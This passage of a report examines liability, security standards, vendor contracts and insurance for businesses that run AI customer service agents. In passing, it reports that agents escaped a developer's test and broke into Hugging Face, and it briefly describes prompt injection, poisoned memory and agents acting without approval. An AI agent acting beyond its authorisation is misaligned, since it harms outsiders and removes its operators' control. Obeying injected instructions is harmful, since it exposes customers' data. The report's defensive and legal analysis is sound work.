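- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.

Both could face prosecution as well as lawsuits, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

The bill would address the intent problem. In a case like Hugging Face, prosecutors would need to show only that OpenAI knew about its agents' abilities and left out reasonable safeguards, not that it wanted them to break in. OpenAI was testing those abilities, so its knowledge would be easy to prove. The bill also sensibly separates developers from operators, because a developer can restrict a model's hacking skills and an operator can decide where to run it. Hawley, in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), similarly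 distinguished reckless design from reckless deployment.

A duty based on fault also encourages care, because a company that takes reasonable precautions is not liable. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, for the development of the most general AI models. But victims would have to prove what safeguards were reasonable, which is difficult when only the developer knows what it tried. The standard of "should have known" also seems too low for a prison sentence, since it could punish an engineer for a mistake, though it is easier to justify in civil claims. The bill is about hacking, so it would do little for a customer whose agent signed them up for an unwanted service plan.

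#### Liability despite reasonable care

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is a form of strict liability.

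Weil makes the most developed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Negligence cases usually concern whether a company failed to take a known precaution. If no known precaution makes a model safe, a developer can take all of them, release the model and leave others to bear the remaining risk. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions or delay the release. Weil adds that a company cannot pay for a true catastrophe after it happens, so he proposes higher damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters.

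The problem of proof strengthens this argument. Suppose a flaw in a model will cause 100 losses of $10,000 each, and the developer could fix it for $400,000:

| Rule | Victims who can prove their case | Developer pays if it leaves the flaw | Does fixing it save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20 of 100 | $200,000 | No |
| Strict liability | 80 of 100 | $800,000 | Yes |

Fixing the flaw would prevent $1 million of harm, so the developer ought to fix it under either rule. But only strict liability gives it a financial reason to do so, because more victims can prove that the agent harmed them than can prove that its developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, makes the same point about evidence kept inside developers' laboratories. Its model bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

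Strict liability works less well when the developer is not the company best able to prevent the harm. If the retailer leaves out the check on email addresses, making the developer pay gives the retailer less reason to add it. The developer has thousands of business customers and cannot inspect how each one changes addresses. It would probably raise its prices for all of them, so careful shops would help pay for harm that careless shops cause. Sharing liability between the developer and the deployer could reduce this problem. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let victims sue everyone in the chain and would divide the cost according to each party's actual contribution.

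#### Which rule fits which harm?

Two earlier federal proposals mix these approaches. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that developers would be liable for some dangerous defects even if they had taken "all possible care". Deployers would be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

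None of the four proposals is law. The case for strict liability seems strongest when a developer's own agents leave a test and harm an outsider, as happened at Hugging Face. The developer chose the model, the test and the safeguards, and it holds nearly all the evidence, while the victim could have done little to avoid becoming a target. Fault-based liability seems better for ordinary deployments, where responsibility for a missing check may lie with the retailer, the vendor or neither.

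Fault would still be hard to prove in those cases, but Congress could make it easier without imposing strict liability. It could adopt the EU's rule that a court presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The customer with the hijacked account would then need only a plausible case to obtain the logs, and a retailer that had kept none would have to explain how it knew its agent had checked the email address.

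## What counts as reasonable security for an agent?

A customer who sues the retailer for negligence has to show that it did not take reasonable care. No court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires of a company that runs an AI agent, so the retailer has to rely on older cases about safety and data security, and on official guidance that is mostly less than a year old.

### What courts consider

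Courts judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, when it could still have prevented the harm. The Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court answered that, at least after the second attack, Wyndham should have realised that a court could find its security inadequate. Attacks on other companies, such as the takeovers at Meta, can also serve as a warning.

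Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Likewise, the retailer can't excuse a missing identity check by proving that most shops' agents lack one. If most of its competitors make the check, omitting it is even harder to defend.

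Courts treat voluntary standards similarly. An expert witness can show the jury a published recommendation that the retailer ignored, and the retailer can explain why the recommendation did not suit its agent. Breaking a safety law is more serious because, in many US states, that alone can establish carelessness.

### The Hand formula

Courts also compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it makes more sense to replace P with the amount by which the precaution reduces it.

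Suppose an identity check on every change of contact details would cost the retailer $25,000 a year. It would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%:

- Expected loss without the check: 5% × $1,000,000 = $50,000
- Expected loss with the check: 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Expected loss avoided: $40,000

The check saves $15,000 a year more than it costs, so leaving it out is hard to defend. A second control at the same price that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would save only $5,000. The retailer could reasonably leave out the second control, even though it would make the agent safer.

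The loss has to include harm to other people, which a court would count. If $700,000 of the $1 million would fall on customers, a retailer that counted only its own $300,000 would expect the check to save $12,000 and would skip it.

The burden also includes the cost to customers, not just the price of the software. If the check turned away 2,000 genuine customers a year and cost each of them $10 in time and trouble, its total cost would be $45,000. It would no longer be worthwhile, and the retailer should look for a better one.

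Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the same considerations: how likely the harm was, how severe it might be and how burdensome the precaution was. The FTC's test for unfair practices is similar. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

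### Where would the 5% come from?

The result depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. The $25,000 check pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by at least 2.5 percentage points. A retailer that estimated a cut from 3% to 1% would reach the opposite conclusion, and it would have trouble proving either estimate right.

Public incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents are compromised, because companies do not report how many agents worked without trouble. Security tests measure how often an attempt succeeds, but the retailer needs to know how likely it is that an attack will succeed in a given year. If 2% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in a year is 2% with one serious attempt and about 64% with 50 independent ones. The retailer can measure the success rate per attempt but can only guess how many attempts there will be.

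The retailer can't learn much from its own history either. If its yearly risk of a loss were 5%, it would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 90% if the risk were 1%. Ten years without a loss would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was low, and no retailer will run the same agent on the same model for that long.

This uncertainty matters less for cheap controls. If comparing the email address with the one on the account costs $2,000 a year, the check pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by 0.2 percentage points. For an expensive control, the retailer should write down its estimates, including the range it considers plausible, before anything goes wrong. Otherwise it would have to reconstruct its reasoning after the harm, when even a remote risk looks obvious. The record does carry a risk of its own, because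 a jury may dislike seeing customers' losses weighed against a budget.

### The EU's security duty

Article 32 of the GDPR requires the retailer, and any vendor that processes personal data for it, to take security measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the way they use the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. This resembles the Hand formula without the numbers. Article 32's examples of suitable measures include encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing. For an agent, regular testing should include retesting whenever the vendor changes the model.

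The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply this duty in 2023, after hackers published data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that an organisation sued for compensation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. In a US negligence claim, the customer normally has to prove that the measures were inadequate. A retailer with European customers therefore needs evidence that its controls worked, such as dated test results, and not just a description of them.

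Breaking Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like the GDPR's notification rules, the duty covers only personal data.

### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act places further duties on deployers of high-risk systems. Apart from keeping logs, a deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
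- assign human oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk; and
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps make certain important decisions about them.

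For the uses in Annex III, these duties start on 2 December 2027. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. None of these duties specifically requires the deployer to defend against prompt injection. The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the Act applies to the provider.

Most customer service agents are outside the high-risk class, because answering questions about orders is not among the listed uses. What matters is the decision the agent makes or influences:

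| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Tracks parcels, explains the returns policy and issues refunds | No |
| Flags refund requests that may be fraudulent | Probably not; the credit category excludes detecting financial fraud |
| Collects missing documents for a loan application | Probably not, if the task is purely procedural and the agent does not profile the applicant |
| Assesses whether a customer is creditworthy | Yes |
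| Sets the price of a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Decides whether somebody qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Infers from a caller's voice that they are angry | Yes, as emotion recognition |

The last row could surprise a retailer, because call centre software may include such a feature. Switching the feature off would probably keep an ordinary support agent outside the class.

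### What the main documents ask for

Some of the published documents mainly describe what can go wrong. The best known is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, and more than 100 people contributed to the list. Its risks include poisoned memory, such as the "July batch" note, and attackers redirecting an agent's goal, as in ForcedLeak, or misusing its identity and privileges, as at Meta. Not every entry involves an outside attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, one entry covers people trusting an agent too much, and another covers agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate.

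The list is a useful starting point for a security review, and a plaintiff could use it to show that an attack was foreseeable, but it does not establish how much protection is enough. NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, but it does not establish this either. Comments close on 18 December.

National cybersecurity agencies go further and recommend specific controls. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, checking permission on every request and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

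One of the agencies' examples closely resembles the retailer's situation. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. It adds another firm's scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. When an attacker takes over the tool, the agent keeps relying on the old permission, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer that suffers this attack will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, because agencies from five countries have published a description of it.

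The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A plaintiff's lawyer would probably quote this advice because, taken literally, it might rule out any support agent that can see a home address. The retailer could reply that a token limited to one customer's orders makes the task low-risk, and that the agencies wrote partly for defence and critical infrastructure.

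The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents took actions nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommends that they block network connections by default where possible, use short-lived credentials and be able to halt an agent immediately. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

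*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that defines control incidents, contains ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but a retailer's refund agent does not fit that description well.

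Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is broader than the security guidance, covering how to assess and limit risks, make people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published the framework in January and updated it on 20 May. The update added case studies and advice on agents from other companies and on people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, customers should know an agent's limits and have a person to contact, whereas employees who work with agents mainly need training. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents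 do.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is the document most likely to appear in a sales presentation, because companies can be certified against it. A certified company needs an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. An outside auditor checks that the company has these in place and follows them, but does not have to test the refund agent by attacking it.

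The document that could be most useful to a security team, a NIST control overlay for AI agents, does not exist yet. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and private companies may adopt. An overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular use, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supporting guidance. More than a year after the project began, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed. The one outline available for review covers predictive AI. Even a finished overlay for agents may not suit the retailer, because DHInsights's examples of single agents are office assistants and coding tools used inside a company.

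| Document | Current version | Legal force | Can anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | "2026" edition, published December 2025 | None | No; it lists risks and sets no pass mark |
| NIST's agent overlays | No draft yet | Likely to be voluntary for private companies | Probably, once NIST specifies the controls |
| Singapore's framework | May 2026 | Voluntary | Partly, with a testing kit released in October |
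| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Yes, but the audit covers management, not resistance to attack |
| Six agencies' joint guidance | May 2026 | Recommendations | Many single controls, but not an agent's overall security |
| UK NCSC's advice | August 2026, interim | Recommendations | Many single controls |
| GDPR, Article 32 | In force since May 2018 | Binding | A regulator or court decides case by case |
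| AI Act, Article 26 | Starts December 2027 for Annex III uses | Binding, for high-risk systems only | Partly, mostly through records and instructions |

The six agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate the security of an agent as a whole, because test results can change with small differences in wording and cover only some real conditions. Singapore is trying to improve testing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Singapore is also introducing accreditation for AI testing firms, which should help deployers choose a competent tester.

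### How many organisations have basic controls?

Surveys on this question are weak evidence, and companies that sell security products pay for many of them. The UK government commissioned one of the more independent surveys in 2024. Of 350 businesses that used or planned to use AI, 47% had no AI-specific security practices, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. The survey predates most companies' use of agents, so its figures are a poor guide to current practice.

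In 2025 the research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals about AI agents on behalf of SailPoint. It found that 82% of their organisations used agents but only 44% had policies to secure them. An organisation can have a policy without enforcing it, so the share with working controls may be lower. SailPoint sells software for managing identities and access, so it benefits if readers find these figures alarming.

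IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report found that, of 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, 13% reported one involving an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. That group contains only about 78 organisations, and without the same figure for companies whose AI was not breached, it is impossible to tell whether missing controls made the difference. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM, which sells security services, sponsored it.

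Together, the surveys suggest that many organisations lack basic controls, but they do not give a reliable current percentage. Respondents can also interpret questions about policies and "proper" controls generously. A better survey would include questions with checkable answers, such as whether the agent's own credential can open any customer's record. Even a reliable finding that most companies lacked a control would not excuse the retailer, just as common practice did not excuse the tug owners.

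### A fair target or a reward for paperwork?

The best argument for standards is that a deployer should be able to find out what the law expects before an incident. A small shop cannot estimate the yearly chance of an account takeover, but it can follow a list of security controls. Regulators need specific requirements too. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a "reasonable" security programme because it did not specify what the company had to do.

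Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include SP 800-53, the catalogue that NIST's overlays will adapt, but not OWASP's list or ISO/IEC 42001.

Critics reply that companies will aim for the certificate instead of the security. The American retailer Target passed an audit of its payment card security in September 2013, and hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it later that year. A retailer could likewise record the risk of account takeover, name an owner for it and schedule a review, in line with ISO/IEC 42001, while its agent continued to send password reset links to strangers. Certificates may still be worth having for commercial reasons if customers or insurers ask for them.

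The six agencies make more than 100 recommendations but give little indication of which matter most for a small deployer. Hardly any retailer will follow them all, so a plaintiff can nearly always find one that the retailer missed. A retailer that tries to cover everything may also spend its budget on trust scores for agents before it has fixed the check on email addresses.

Both sides are partly right, and the difference depends mostly on whether a requirement can fail a test. The agencies' pessimism concerns the agent as a whole, including how the model will behave. Limits that ordinary software enforces are much easier to check. The retailer could test four of the recommendations from the six agencies and the NCSC like this:

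| Recommendation | Evidence on paper | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access to its task | An access policy | Use a token for one customer to request another's order; the orders service should refuse |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | A list of such actions | Tell the agent to save a new email address; nothing should change until an employee approves |
| Stop agents from altering logs | A logging policy | Try to delete an entry with the agent's credentials |
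| Be able to halt the agent at once | An incident plan | Revoke a test token and time how long each service keeps accepting it |

A retailer that runs these tests after every change and keeps the results has better evidence of reasonable care than one with only a certificate. A court might still find that the retailer should have tested something else. The standards are most useful for choosing what to test, and the Hand formula for deciding which failures to fix first.

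Congress may eventually give deployers a more official standard to meet. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover continuous checks on agents' actions, security evaluations and tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory of their agents. NIST's existing work on agent identity could supply part of the standards, though Booth has so far set out only design principles.

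The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work. That could influence other companies, because a standard that large suppliers follow soon becomes evidence of common practice. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products and could gain customers from it. Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, so this one may not pass. Even if it became law this month, the standards might not arrive until December 2027.

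## Can the loss be passed on by contract or insurance?

Suppose a fault in the vendor's software causes the retailer's agent to show 2,000 customers' records to strangers, and the retailer owes each customer $200, or $400,000 in all. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the retailer can recover at most that amount from the vendor and must bear the other $340,000 unless an insurer covers it.

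### Warranties, indemnities and caps

A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the agent will work as its manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that other people bring. If a customer sues the retailer over something the vendor's indemnity covers, the vendor pays for the defence and any damages. A liability cap is the most one party has to pay the other under the contract.

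The retailer may recover less than the $60,000 cap. It first has to show that the vendor broke a promise or was careless. Most contracts also exclude consequential losses, which follow only indirectly from a breach, and the vendor may argue that these include compensation for customers. The cap is normally based only on fees already paid, so three months into a contract at $5,000 a month, it would be $15,000.

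### What developers and vendors promise

The standard business terms in OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models, and Sierra sells customer service agents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Works as documented in all material respects | None; "as is" | Works substantially as documented |
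| Promise about accuracy | None | None | None |
| Outsiders' claims it will pay for | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months; twice that for some data breaches |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities | Indemnities, infringement of intellectual property |

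The OpenAI column is based on the May 2025 version of its agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions from the version dated 1 January 2026 in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

None of these companies offers to pay if an agent refunds the wrong person or misstates a returns policy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities could help if a photographer sued the retailer over an image the agent generated, but that is a much less likely problem for a support agent. Sierra's indemnity covers its platform and excludes claims arising from the agent's output.

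#### Security

OpenAI promises to follow its own security measures and to supply an independent audit report once a year on request. If it breaks that promise, a business customer can claim indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes. But the 12-month cap still limits the total the customer can recover, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

Sierra promises "reasonable" safeguards and notice of security incidents without undue delay, but its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) defines a security incident as a breach "attributable to Sierra". If a stranger used prompt injection to make the agent reveal other customers' orders, Sierra could blame the retailer for giving the agent access to every order, and the retailer could reply that Sierra's platform followed the stranger's instructions. Whether the higher cap applies depends on how that dispute is resolved.

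#### Wrong actions

All three companies make the business customer responsible for checking that the model's output suits its purpose. Anthropic also requires the customer to warn its users to check factual statements before relying on them. The retailer therefore has to display a warning that would probably do little to protect it from its customers' claims.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and related features. Under the terms, whoever uses these is responsible for the agents' actions, for supervising them and for any payments they make.

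Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026) go furthest. Horizon lets a retailer's agent contact customers first, for example to offer them a renewal. If the agent acts within the retailer's configuration, the terms treat the retailer as having authorised the action. They also treat any offer the agent makes as the retailer's own, without requiring that the offer fall within the configuration. If the retailer sets a maximum discount of 15% and the agent offers 40%, Sierra can still treat that as the retailer's offer. The retailer could argue that the platform did not work as documented, but that claim would be subject to the liability cap.

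#### Indemnities from the retailer

The retailer may also have to cover claims against its suppliers. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a business customer must cover, without a cap, third-party claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's own applications. If the retailer had built its agent directly on OpenAI's model and an injured customer sued OpenAI, the retailer could have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages.

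Sierra's main agreement contains a narrower obligation. The retailer must cover claims that an agent violates privacy rights or breaks the law, but only to the extent that the retailer developed the agent. This obligation is also uncapped.

### How typical are these terms?

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the public terms of 86 generative AI tools, collected between January and May 2025. Of these tools, 97.7% had terms that excluded or limited warranties, 84.9% had a term meant to rule out negligence claims, and 88.4% let the provider alone change the terms. The study left out cloud infrastructure and products that rely on private contracts, so its figures describe what a small shop accepts by clicking "I agree" better than what a large retailer negotiates.

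*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the terms of six services from an EU consumer's perspective. All six disclaimed responsibility for quality, including for paying users.

Signed contracts are better evidence of what businesses agree to. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 agreements sent by 2,223 companies, though some are confidentiality agreements. Of the contracts for online software signed in the year to June 2026, 96% capped liability at one year's fees or a similar single multiple of the fees paid. Only 3.8% had a higher cap for privacy and security breaches, so Sierra's standard offer of twice the fees is better than most. These companies all started from Common Paper's free templates, and large buyers that use their own contracts may get better terms.

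Business terms are still much better than consumer terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, a May 2026 analysis of coding agents' terms, quotes an Anthropic clause that limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. The paper also found that Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them. The retailer should therefore stop employees from running company agents on personal accounts.

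### Why the cap does not bind customers

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, and Sierra's agreement expressly creates no rights or obligations for anyone else. The 2,000 customers never accepted the vendor's cap, so they can sue the vendor for negligence and claim their full loss if they can prove it.

So it can matter a lot whom the customers sue. If they sue only the retailer and it pays $400,000, the cap will probably limit what it can recover from the vendor to $60,000, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. If they sue the vendor instead, the vendor could owe the whole $400,000. It might then use an indemnity like Sierra's to demand some of that money from the retailer, by arguing that the retailer developed the part of the agent that failed.

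Some limits are also unenforceable between the parties themselves. California law governs Sierra's agreement, and a California statute voids terms that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the statute also applies to terms that only limit damages. A vendor could therefore usually rely on its cap if it was careless, but not if it deliberately harmed the retailer.

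A contract also cannot change the duties that a statute gives each company. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that the parties can divide tasks and costs, but the facts determine who counts as a provider or deployer under the AI Act.

### What can the retailer negotiate?

A retailer that pays $60,000 a year is unlikely to get unlimited liability for wrong actions. The vendor would be taking on a possible loss many times its revenue from the contract, in a system whose permissions the retailer controls. Even a moderately higher cap would help, though:

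| Cap for data breaches | Most the vendor pays | Left with the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Two years' fees | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Five years' fees | $300,000 | $100,000 |

In Common Paper's data, 2.7% of contracts had a double cap for some claims and 1.7% had a fivefold one. A retailer that asks for a cap of five times the fees will therefore probably have to settle for less. It should also ask the vendor to agree that the cost of notifying and compensating customers is a direct loss. Otherwise the vendor can argue that the contract excludes these losses altogether, and a higher cap may be worth little.

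Some of the most useful terms cost the vendor little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends audit rights, adequate logging and notice of breaches in time for the customer to meet its own legal deadline. For the retailer's agent, these could become:

- **Logs.** The vendor supplies the tool calls, model version and token records for any conversation within 24 hours of a request, and keeps them for an agreed period.
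- **Notice.** The vendor reports suspected breaches within 24 hours, including breaches at its own suppliers.
- **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before replacing the model, so that the retailer can test the new one.
- **Emergency contact.** Someone at the vendor can revoke the agent's credentials at any hour.

Sierra offers audit reports and certificates on request, but these would not show why the agent opened a particular order. The retailer would need the logs to prove that the platform was at fault, so without them it might not recover even the capped amount.

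The retailer can also require the vendor to carry insurance, as 13% of Common Paper's contracts did. Insurance makes it more likely that the vendor can pay what it owes, but it does not raise the liability cap. A vendor with a $5 million policy and a $60,000 cap still owes the retailer at most $60,000.

### Which insurance policy would pay?

Businesses usually buy separate policies for different kinds of loss. Cyber insurance can cover the cost of responding to a data breach and the claims that follow. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers claims that the insured made a mistake in providing a service. General liability insurance covers injuries, damage to physical property and a few other wrongs, such as libel. Crime insurance covers the insured's own losses from theft and fraud.

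Fenwick, a law firm, explains that insurers used to deal with AI only implicitly, so a cyber policy might respond to a breach involving AI and a technology E&O policy to a software error. The retailer's likely losses would fall roughly as follows, though policies differ:

| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shows customers' records to strangers | Cyber | The policy may require a break-in |
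| The agent gives customers wrong advice and they sue | E&O | Many shops don't have this cover |
| The retailer honours a discount the agent promised | Possibly none | Liability policies often exclude debts under a contract |
| The agent turns off a family's freezer | General liability | An AI exclusion |
| Fraudsters talk the agent into paying refunds | Crime | The agent was authorised to pay |
| The agent orders 9,000 kettles instead of 900 | Probably none | Nobody stole anything and no outsider was harmed |

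If the retailer's cyber policy covers the leaked records with a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays $290,000 of the remaining $340,000. If the policy covers only records taken in a break-in, the retailer may have to pay the full $340,000.

#### Authorised but wrong

Refund fraud is a difficult case because the agent used a valid credential to do something it was allowed to do. US courts have disagreed about similar losses caused by people. In *Pestmaster v. Travelers* (2016), a company had authorised a payroll contractor to withdraw money from its account, and the contractor kept some of it. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer fraud cover applied only to unauthorised transfers. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), employees wired $4.8 million to a thief after getting emails that seemed to come from the company's president. Another appeals court held that the insurer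 had to pay because the thief had manipulated the email system to make the messages look genuine.

A customer who lies to the agent in the chat has not manipulated the retailer's computers in the way the fraudsters did in *Medidata*, so the insurer would have a good argument for refusing the claim. An injected instruction hidden in a delivery note is closer to that case. Some crime policies have an extension for payments made under deception, but if it covers only deceived employees, the insurer can point out that the agent is not an employee.

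The 8,100 extra kettles that the agent ordered by mistake cost $162,000, at $20 each. Insurers generally treat a bad purchase as an ordinary business risk, and they may do the same when an agent makes it. The retailer therefore has to prevent this loss with a spending limit.

### The generative AI exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel "arising out of" generative AI. Other forms remove only part of that cover.

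Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. The retailer's support agent clearly meets that definition.

General liability insurance seldom covered purely financial losses, so these exclusions may change less for a shop than their breadth suggests. The retailer would lose cover for the freezer and for a case like the one in Munich, where Google's AI falsely linked publishers to scams. It probably never had cover under this policy for a hijacked account or a wrong refund.

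An exclusion in an E&O policy would matter more. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies and for policies that protect company directors and people who manage benefit plans. A retailer whose E&O insurer adopted similar wording could lose its main cover for an agent's bad advice.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing exclusions with regulators, but a filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion without requiring it to. One interviewee expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly in most kinds of policy. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give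 the first real indication.

A policy that does not mention AI may be better for the retailer than one that does, since US courts usually resolve unclear wording in favour of the insured. But the retailer might have to go to court before the insurer pays. Before renewal, the retailer could ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers each of the six losses in the table above.

### Insurance for agents, and AIUC-1

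A few companies now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot gives correct answers 95% of the time when the policy starts and only 85% a year later, the policy could pay for claims that result from the decline. It might not cover a claim from a customer misled by a chatbot whose error rate had always been 5%, although the customer's loss would be the same.

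The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025, links insurance to a certificate. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, announced insurance for its agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate.

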